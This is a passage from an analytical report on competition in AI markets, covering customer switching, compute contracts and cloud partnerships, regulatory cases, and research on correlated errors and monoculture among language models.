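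But Egan and colleagues also found that customers leave easily. Only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's paying customers were still with it a year later, which is low for a subscription, and more people switched when a developer released a major model. Some of those who left may have stopped paying for AI altogether, so the researchers built a model of consumer demand. It indicated that people care a lot about price and much less about which company supplies the product. The researchers expect this to limit prices unless one developer pulls far ahead in quality.

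People who use several chatbots can compare them and switch gradually from one to another. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, contrast this with web browsers, where people mostly relied on one, and consider it a reason to doubt that one AI product will take the whole market. Egan and colleagues found that fewer paying customers now use more than one provider, as the products have come to do the same things. Fewer customers therefore have a second subscription to switch to, but the similarity also makes each product easier to replace.

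These findings apply to people who choose to pay. Most consumers use free chatbots or none, and a default setting on a phone may matter more to them than price. Chan and colleagues add that a chatbot, unlike a browser, costs its provider money each time someone uses it, and that this favours companies that can cover the cost from other businesses.

The three largest companies are the same in sales to businesses as in sales to consumers, but their order is different. Fideres cites estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in business use of APIs and leads in coding.

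### The case that competition is healthy

The consultancy RBB Economics makes a broad case for optimism in CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), published in November. The report's sponsor, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), is a trade association for technology firms. RBB had reached similar conclusions for the same sponsor in *Prompt (market) response* (2025) and in a study of the Asia-Pacific region, CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026). The sponsorship is a reason to check which figures RBB chose, though it doesn't make them wrong.

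Jones (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*, sets out the main findings:

- The price of GPT-4's level of performance fell by 98 percent, to about $0.40 per million tokens at the end of 2025.
- The top place on a coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months.
- In 2025, 28 firms launched more than 90 models.
- Start-ups earned 63 percent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent a year earlier.
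- Some 78 percent of companies use models from at least two families, and 59 percent use three or more.
- On one large service for developers, the three largest US developers' combined share of usage fell from about 72 to 29 percent in the year to June 2026.

RBB concludes that governments should watch the market but avoid broad regulation in advance. Its evidence makes it hard to argue that one firm has already won, but is less useful for predicting whether several will still be competing in ten years.

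A low price may reflect low costs or investors covering losses. Prices for hosting open-weight models help distinguish the two. Hosts don't pay to train the models, and in late 2025, 14 open-weight models each had at least ten competing hosts. Their prices should therefore be fairly close to the cost of running the models, unless investors are subsidising the hosts too. These prices have fallen, which suggests that much of the fall in AI prices comes from lower costs.

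If a closed model costs about as much to run as an open-weight model with the same score, a price six or ten times higher leaves a large margin over running costs. Developers spend that margin and more on training, research and free users. Fideres wrote in the summer of 2026 that no developer was making a profit on its own, and described the losses as a bet on high profits later.

Anthropic's prices, at least, do not seem to depend on a huge subsidy. The company had an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The loss was about 3 percent of revenue, so a modest price rise could have covered it if customers had stayed.

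RBB's figures on entry are weaker evidence about the top of the market. The number of developers doubled in 2025, while the number selling closed models stayed at ten. The lead on a leaderboard can also change 13 times among only two or three firms. Customers still benefit because they get a better model each time, but the contest could end if one of the firms ran out of money. The revenue of application start-ups is a separate matter, because many of them depend on models rented from the leading developers.

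The fall from 72 to 29 percent is in the three US developers' share of tokens, not their share of spending. If they charged six times as much per token as everyone else, the average difference Nagle and Yue found between closed and open-weight models, their share of spending would have fallen from 94 to 71 percent. A developer can therefore lose most of its share of tokens and keep most of its share of revenue, though the real figures could differ a good deal, since some of the three developers' rivals also sell expensive models.

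A firm that uses several models may still rely on one supplier. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of these firms still put more than 90 percent of their usage on one model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were only experimenting with the others. Given what Azure offered, many were probably comparing one OpenAI model with another. RBB's survey figure is better in this respect because it counts families of models, but it doesn't measure how much firms use each family.

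Even a little experience with a second supplier could make it easier to leave the first. Fideres worries that switching will be hard because of what a company builds around its main model, such as automated workflows, connections to other software and staff training, but acknowledges that AI may become good enough to adapt these to a rival's model. Usage figures don't show how easily a company could switch. Two companies might each send 5 percent of their work to a second supplier, but one could move the rest within a week while the other would first have to rebuild its customer service system.

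## Contracts, filings and legal cases on chips, cloud and distribution

Customers can choose among dozens of AI developers, but nearly all of those developers depend on the same few suppliers of chips and data centres. Developers also need a way to reach customers, and a handful of companies control the phones, office software and messaging apps that people already use. Contracts, stock-market filings and legal cases show these dependencies more clearly than prices do.

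### Who makes the chips and who owns them

Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. Nvidia keeps its customers partly through CUDA, a software platform that many developers use to program its chips and that works only with Nvidia chips. Nvidia estimated in May 2023 that four million developers were using CUDA, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report. A company with years of code written for CUDA may have to adapt much of it to run on another company's chips.

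Nvidia's strongest competitors are its own customers. Four or five of them have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The big cloud companies now design chips too, including Google's TPUs, Microsoft's Maia and Amazon's main training chip, Trainium. Google has gone furthest, and at the end of 2025 it owned more AI compute than any other company, mainly because of its TPUs, Epoch AI found. When the FTC staff wrote their report, outside developers could only rent these chips through the cloud. Anthropic has since planned to buy a large number of TPUs, according to Epoch AI.

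Companies can compete with Nvidia in chips, but those that have done so on a large scale had enough computing work of their own to keep the chips busy. A start-up without that work would first have to persuade customers to leave CUDA. The new designs also do little to reduce dependence on TSMC, which manufactures Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch combined Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending to work out who had bought which chips. It converted each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing top speeds on one kind of arithmetic. The data miss some owners, and a chip's top speed is only a rough guide to how useful it is.

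If the five companies had equal shares, they would contribute about 1,000 points to the HHI. Their real shares are unequal, so the true figure is higher, but five large owners are still far from a monopoly. In December 2025, Broadband Breakfast reported Wheeler's warning that three companies controlled two thirds of AI compute. On Epoch AI's figures, that would leave only about 4 percent for the fourth and fifth largest owners together, which looks too low. Wheeler may have meant the market for rented compute.

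Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies rather than owning it (Epoch AI). OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half (Epoch AI). In principle, this leaves plenty of capacity for other developers to rent, though companies presumably use much of it for other work, such as choosing advertisements.

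### What a leading developer has to commit

In October 2026, Anthropic applied to go public, which required it to publish its finances. Its amended prospectus of November 2 added third-quarter results, with revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $68 billion.

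Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276 billion for computing capacity as they deliver it, whether or not it uses that capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion in compute from Elon Musk's SpaceX through 2029, but either side could leave the first of those contracts with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital.

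The $895 billion overstates the fixed cost of entry in the free-entry model, because the payments stretch over many years and much of the capacity will answer customers' queries, so a developer with fewer customers would need less of it. But the contracts do turn a running cost into a fixed one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic would still have to pay its bills. If demand fell, Anthropic would gain from almost any sale that used its idle chips, so it would have good reason to cut prices sharply. A smaller rival might not survive those cuts, and Anthropic might not either.

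Long contracts also give large developers cheaper compute. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. A newcomer that no supplier trusts with a ten-year contract would pay the higher price for all its compute. This economy of scale doesn't come from training, and it probably grows when chips are scarce.

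The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic $65 billion in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion altogether and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion. A successful newcomer might therefore catch up without losing hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would have to convince suppliers and investors that it could pay bills of that size.

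Some suppliers lend to the developers they supply. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus. Under one of them, the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash rent for chips. Interest is normally 9 percent a year and is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Credit like this lowers the barrier for a developer that the supplier believes in, but it also gives the supplier some say over who can compete.

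The filing also contains evidence of competition. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or roughly 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. A company with secure market power would have less need to cut prices or offer discounts.

### Inside the cloud partnerships

The FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency can demand documents from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. The staff had material up to September 2024. They combined many of their findings to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company held which rights.

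Each partnership began with an investment, and by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The cloud companies received large ownership stakes and some revenue-sharing rights. Some could also influence the developers through board seats or a right to be consulted.

The developers then agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, and the developer spends $3 billion of it on the company's compute, which costs $1.8 billion to provide. The cloud company makes a $1.2 billion profit on the compute, which reduces the net cost of its stake to $2.8 billion. An outside investor would have to pay the full $4 billion for the same stake.

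Cloud spending commitments have since grown larger than the investments. In April 2026, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $20 billion of it tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. The new investment can cover at most a quarter of that spending, so Anthropic needs customers or other investors to pay for the rest.

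Several partnerships restricted how AI developers could work with other cloud companies. Even without a restriction, switching providers can take a long time because a developer has to adapt its software to different chips. The FTC staff worried that these obstacles together could keep developers from leaving.

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far gained more freedom to choose their suppliers. OpenAI now gets compute from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, once its exclusive provider, so Microsoft has not stifled it in the way Korinek and Vipra feared. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that lets Anthropic spread its work over Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. Anthropic also plans to run more of its work in data centres leased for its own use. But it says the software took "years of significant investment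 to build", and a small developer may be stuck with the cloud it started on.

The partnerships also give the cloud companies information. In an internal document quoted by the FTC, one of them called this a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". In another document, a cloud company reasoned that it would learn to refine models sooner by working with a developer than by waiting for its own models to mature. A cloud company that sells models can therefore learn from a competitor while renting it computers. Anthropic warns investors of the same danger in its prospectus. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, though, so the warning is weaker evidence than the cloud companies' own documents.

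The investors have less formal control than the size of their investments might suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company organised by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 percent, according to Rijo. The investors' influence comes more from what they supply and the conditions attached to it. Google, for instance, can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

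Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, disputed the FTC staff's concerns with the support of a second commissioner, arguing that the study was too narrow and brief to support broad conclusions. The staff themselves said that they had not done a formal legal or economic analysis. The documents establish that the cloud companies had ways to hold their partners back, but not that any of them did so.

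### When foreclosure would pay

In *AI Antitrust*, Bologa (2026) quotes Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, who worries that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI products through lower prices or better access to compute. Whether that would be profitable depends on what the company gives up.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. Suppose a cloud company makes a $30 profit on $100 of compute, and the developer that rents it earns $200 from customers. If the cloud company cut the developer off, it would lose the $30 but might win some of those customers for its own model. At a profit of 50 cents on each dollar of model sales, it would have to win $60 in sales, or 30 percent of the developer's lost revenue, to break even. It would also reduce the value of any stake it held in the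 developer.

Foreclosure is therefore most tempting for a cloud company whose own models are popular, and Google fits that description most clearly. A chip shortage adds to the temptation, because the company can rent the capacity it withholds from a rival to another customer and may lose nothing. Long contracts protect the developers that have them. Smaller developers can suffer in a shortage even when nobody intends to shut them out. An employee of one cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that the discounts were encouraging them to hoard.

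The partnerships have also had benefits despite these risks. The cloud companies gave their partners discounted compute, designed chips around the partners' models and sold those models to their own business customers. Money from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic become one of OpenAI's strongest rivals, even though Google sells competing models. Banning such partnerships in 2023 might have left the market more concentrated than it is now.

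This defence seems strong for the partnerships the FTC studied but weaker for later developers. A cloud company gains from backing one strong challenger to OpenAI but gains less from backing a third or fourth, especially if the newcomer would compete with a developer in which the company already owns a large stake.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

US law requires companies to notify the government before certain large mergers and acquisitions, but a deal to hire a start-up's staff and license its technology, like Microsoft's with Inflection, may not count as one.

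FTC staff describe two more such deals. In June 2024, Amazon hired executives from Adept, which was building AI agents, and licensed its technology. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have diverted a great deal of attention from its product to fundraising. In August, Google hired the co-founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its models. Character.AI continued operating but said it would use other companies' models more.

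Customers could still use Character.AI's product after the deal, so a count of firms would not change, but the company had become a much weaker developer of competing models. How much competition the deals removed depends on what would have happened without them. If Adept was about to run out of money, Amazon may have saved its research from going to waste, but if Adept could have raised more, the deal removed a future competitor. The start-ups' owners were paid either way, so they had a reason to favour the deals.

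### Access to the strongest models

Companies that build applications face a similar danger from the developers whose models they use. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through. In July, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in a $2.4 billion licensing deal, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company.

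Most companies would hesitate to supply a direct competitor, so this episode does not prove that Anthropic planned to monopolise coding tools. But Windsurf lost a main component of its product within a week, and all it had done was attract a buyer. Anthropic also sells its own coding tool, so it was Windsurf's competitor as well as its supplier.

AI developers may come to have stronger reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If a new model can speed up its developer's research, selling it can also speed up competitors' research. The developer would have to weigh months of revenue against a longer lead. When several developers are at the frontier, one that withholds its model loses sales to rivals. A developer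 that was well ahead would lose much less.

### Defaults on phones, office software and messaging

A company with a good model can struggle to reach customers if rivals control the products people already use. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) counts 29 Google products linked to the Gemini assistant, including Android, Gmail and Maps. Microsoft's Copilot draws on 18, including Windows, Word and Teams.

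These links can help an assistant get noticed first, because it comes with the phone or the spreadsheet. It may also be able to read people's email and calendar, while a rival has to ask the company that owns those services for access. An assistant that can find a meeting in the calendar and move it is more useful than one that can only suggest moving it, even if the second has a slightly better model.

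The owner of a messaging service can directly exclude rival chatbots. Meta changed WhatsApp's rules for businesses so that companies could not use the service to offer general-purpose chatbots, although Meta's own assistant would stay in the app. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated. A newcomer that had relied on WhatsApp could have lost its customers there even if its product had not become any worse.

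Being the default assistant has not decided which chatbot leads so far. ChatGPT became the most popular even though OpenAI had no phone operating system, widely used browser or office suite, and Microsoft's dominance in office software has not made Copilot the leader. Gemini has gained many users through Google's other products, but they seem to open it far less often than ChatGPT's users open ChatGPT. People may try the assistant that comes with their phone but keep using the one they prefer. Sticking with a preferred assistant is easier when it is a chatbot, which needs only a question, than when it is an agent that needs access to the user's accounts.

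### Personal agents as the next gateway

Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents that can act for consumers. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, warns that a few companies could come to control this market. Colville, presenting the report, expects developers to try to make one agent the place where people shop, book holidays, read news and deal with the government.

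A search engine lists several shops for the customer to choose from, but an AI agent can make the choice for them. A shop that the agent leaves out may lose the sale without the customer ever learning that it existed. Colville fears that dominant agents would charge shops high commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and use personal data to charge each person the most they would pay. If a shop makes $8 on a $100 sale, a 5 percent commission takes more than half its profit. The shop could refuse to pay only if enough customers still found it in other ways.

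Sine (2026) makes a similar argument in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* and notes that some AI companies have signed licensing deals that help particular news outlets appear prominently in answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and websites and would lose business if fewer people visited websites, so he has a commercial interest in the matter as well as experience of it.

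The main objection is that an agent can only act as a gateway if its users find it hard to leave. Colville accepts that the risks are lower where people can easily change agents, because a company that steered its users badly would lose them. Egan and colleagues found that few customers keep an AI subscription for long. An agent could also weaken existing gatekeepers by comparing every shop instead of only the ones that appear first on Amazon.

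However, those habits formed with chatbots. Switching agents may mean giving a new company access to email, bank accounts and household devices, then teaching the new agent one's preferences. Bad service from an agent is also hard to notice, because users don't see, for example, the cheaper flight it left out. The outcome may depend on whether users can move their data and connections to another agent in an afternoon. Consumer agents are only a few months old, so nobody has good figures on that yet.

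### Investigations in progress

Competition authorities have started asking questions about chips and the distribution of models. Bologa lists most of the cases open as of December 1, 2026.

| Case | What is at issue | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Arm (US Federal Trade Commission) | Whether Arm is exploiting its control of essential processor designs as it starts to compete in data-centre chips | Reported investigation, no decision |
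| Nvidia and Hugging Face (US Department of Justice) | Whether the purchase could block a major route for distributing models or tie developers to Nvidia chips | Inquiry, no decision |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face (EU) | Whether Nvidia would keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips | Regulators examining Nvidia's pledge |
| Nvidia and Run:ai (EU) | Whether the EU could review a deal that fell below its usual revenue threshold | Court ruling due December 16 |
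| Microsoft–Inflection, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic (UK) | Whether the deals were mergers that could harm competition | Closed by January 2025 |

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion may be the most important case for open-weight models, because developers use the site to publish and download them. Critics fear that Nvidia would make the models work best on its own chips. Ten civil society organisations told European authorities that people could end up depending on one chip company instead of a few model developers. Nvidia says the site will continue to support many kinds of chips and clouds. It has some reason to do so, since free models increase demand for chips, but it would benefit more if that demand were for its own chips.

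The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million. Nvidia may expect rapid growth, or it may value the site's influence over developers more than its sales. EU merger review normally requires at least two of the companies to have more than €250 million each in EU sales, and Hugging Face does not. The Run:ai ruling could therefore affect whether European regulators can review purchases like this one.

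The UK's decisions give some support to the companies. The Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team as a merger, so similar deals can be reviewed there, but it found no serious threat to competition. In March 2025 it also dropped its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. In both cases it was examining a particular deal under merger law, not whether many such deals, each harmless by itself, could leave the market with fewer independent developers.

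The US FTC's study of the cloud partnerships has not led to a ruling against any of the companies. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. Ferguson, who had dissented from parts of the report, became FTC chairman a few days after its release.

### Influence over the rules

Lobbying disclosures offer a little evidence of how hard AI companies try to shape the rules that they and their rivals must follow. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported more than $24 million in 2024, though that covered all its business, including social media and privacy. The established companies thus had far more experienced lobbying operations than the new developers, which were building theirs quickly.

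Lobbying disclosures list total spending and the subjects discussed, but rarely what a company asked for or whether it succeeded. Companies also lobby against each other. Meta had reasons to defend open-weight models while it was giving them away, and a developer that sells closed models might prefer tighter limits. If their efforts cancel out, high spending may change very little.

Which companies a rule favors matters more than how much was spent lobbying on it. A safety test that costs every developer $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales, but Anthropic earned that much in about 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The rule might still be worth having. To show that lobbying had entrenched the leaders, a researcher would need to connect a company's request to the text of a rule and show that competitors left the market or stayed out because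 of that rule.

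## Experiments on whether competing AI systems behave alike

Market shares and contracts show how many suppliers a customer can choose from, but not how different their products are. Suppose three banks use AI to screen loan applications, and each wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If all three use the same model, they make the same errors, and the chance is 10 percent. Among 100,000 good applicants, 10,000 would be rejected by every bank instead of 100. Each bank's accuracy is the same in both cases, and so is the lending market's HHI, which is 3,333 if the banks are of equal size.

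Buying from different developers doesn't guarantee the lower figure. Suppose the banks use three different models, but all three reject the same 5 percent of good applicants, perhaps because the training data included few people with irregular incomes. Even if the banks' other errors are independent, about 5 percent of good applicants cannot get a loan from any of the banks. Adding more banks would not help these applicants if the new banks' models rejected them too.

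When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop that every farmer has planted.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even without a sudden disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm from a single vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

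If both firms start with recruiters and one switches to the algorithm, that firm gains because it chooses better. This hurts the other firm, because whenever it hires second, its rival is more likely to have taken the best candidate. If the algorithm is accurate enough, the second firm will do better by switching too, but it may recover only part of its loss, since it gets the algorithm's second choice whenever it hires second. Both firms can then end up with worse hires on average than when they used recruiters, and neither can do better by returning to recruiters alone while the other keeps the algorithm.

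Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second, so the firm that hires second benefits from an independent ranking. The second is that this firm does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. The algorithm must also be only somewhat better than the recruiters, because both firms gain from using one that is far better.

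Whether an independent ranking is valuable depends on the kind of errors rankings contain. In one standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, both conditions always hold. In another, the Plackett–Luce model, the firm that hires second has the same chance of getting each remaining candidate whether or not it shares its rival's ranking, so monoculture has no effect.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one case with two firms and three candidates, the total quality of the hires fell by about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there did not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". But Kleinberg and Raghavan's totals measure only the quality of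 the people hired, not the harm to an applicant whom every firm wrongly rejects.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. It divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected by chance. In the example of the three banks, this ratio is 1 if the banks' errors are independent and 100 if they share a model.

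The researchers trained groups of simple models on credit and census data, using either the same records for every model in a group or separate samples from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on a shared model called CLIP failed the same people less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

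In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared finished models from many developers. In one test, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In another test, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

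Random picking is a low standard of comparison, though, because even students who have never met fall for the same trick questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on the available answers and how tempting the wrong ones are. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, but this may be because accurate models miss only the questions that are unusually hard or misleading.

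A customer with several suppliers also needs to know how often all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. This would almost never happen if the models' errors were independent. A standard statistical model based on the similarity between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 percent, so comparing models two at a time can make a group of suppliers look safer than it is. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be about 3 to 8 percent. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

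The results vary widely between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, with 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.90 among a group of models that performed worse.

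*The Oracle's Fingerprint* contrasts its result with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human figures come from different questions and surprising events make forecasters' errors similar even when their methods differ. For example, if three forecasters independently give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 90 percentage points.

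### Similar answers to open-ended questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 chatbot requests that have no correct answer and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software that converts text into numbers to measure how close the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "sleek, without compromising".

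Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which were close to 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, so some extra similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

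Some of the repetition is obvious without a similarity score. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team collected a usable set of human answers to compare against.

Customers can reduce the repetition somewhat by changing their instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried instructions such as asking for an original metaphor or telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that expressed an identifiable idea, the most effective instructions reduced the most common idea's share from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but they did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. Two companies that rent the same model but instruct it differently may therefore get less similar results than a laboratory test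 with identical instructions suggests.

Similarity can also help customers, since close substitutes tend to keep prices down, but it exposes them to any error that all the models share.

### Hiring in simulations and in practice

Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. They had 20 language models rate real résumés and assumed that each firm would interview its top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a mix of models, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 percent would get no interview. Using different models from one company was only somewhat worse for applicants than using a random mix from several, so the number of different models mattered far more than the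 number of companies that had built them.

Some of the 20 percent may have been unsuitable for the job. The number of interviews also differs from the number of jobs. When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one vacancy to fill, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The favoured applicants could choose among several offers. The firms did worse because they were less likely to hire the best applicants.

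*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real decisions, using the vendor pymetrics's records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics used the results to recommend some of them to each employer. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation. The models turned down 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if they had decided independently and been equally strict, only about 0.02 percent of these people would have been rejected everywhere. The researchers also did a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate, and again found far more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

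Much of this probably came from shared data about the applicants. Employers usually had different models, but pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could have that result used in every application through pymetrics for almost a year.

Statistical independence is a demanding standard here too, because careful recruiters who never spoke to each other would still reject many of the same weak applicants. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Applicants in that experiment were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that could lead employers to agree. The contrast therefore doesn't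 show how much of the agreement at pymetrics came from its algorithms, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality.

They also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models and found that every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of positions, people had to apply for 25 to reduce their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

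### Pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Firms can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 at a competitive one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $15 on the first day, $5 more than before. If the rival then charges the competitive price for ten days, the first shop earns $4 a day less, or $40 in total, so the price cut leaves it $35 worse off.

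The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price without being instructed to cooperate. Each program set prices for one firm in a simulated market, using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and tracks the profit that follows. The programs could observe past prices but could not communicate. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such high prices depends on the timing of price changes and on what each program can observe.

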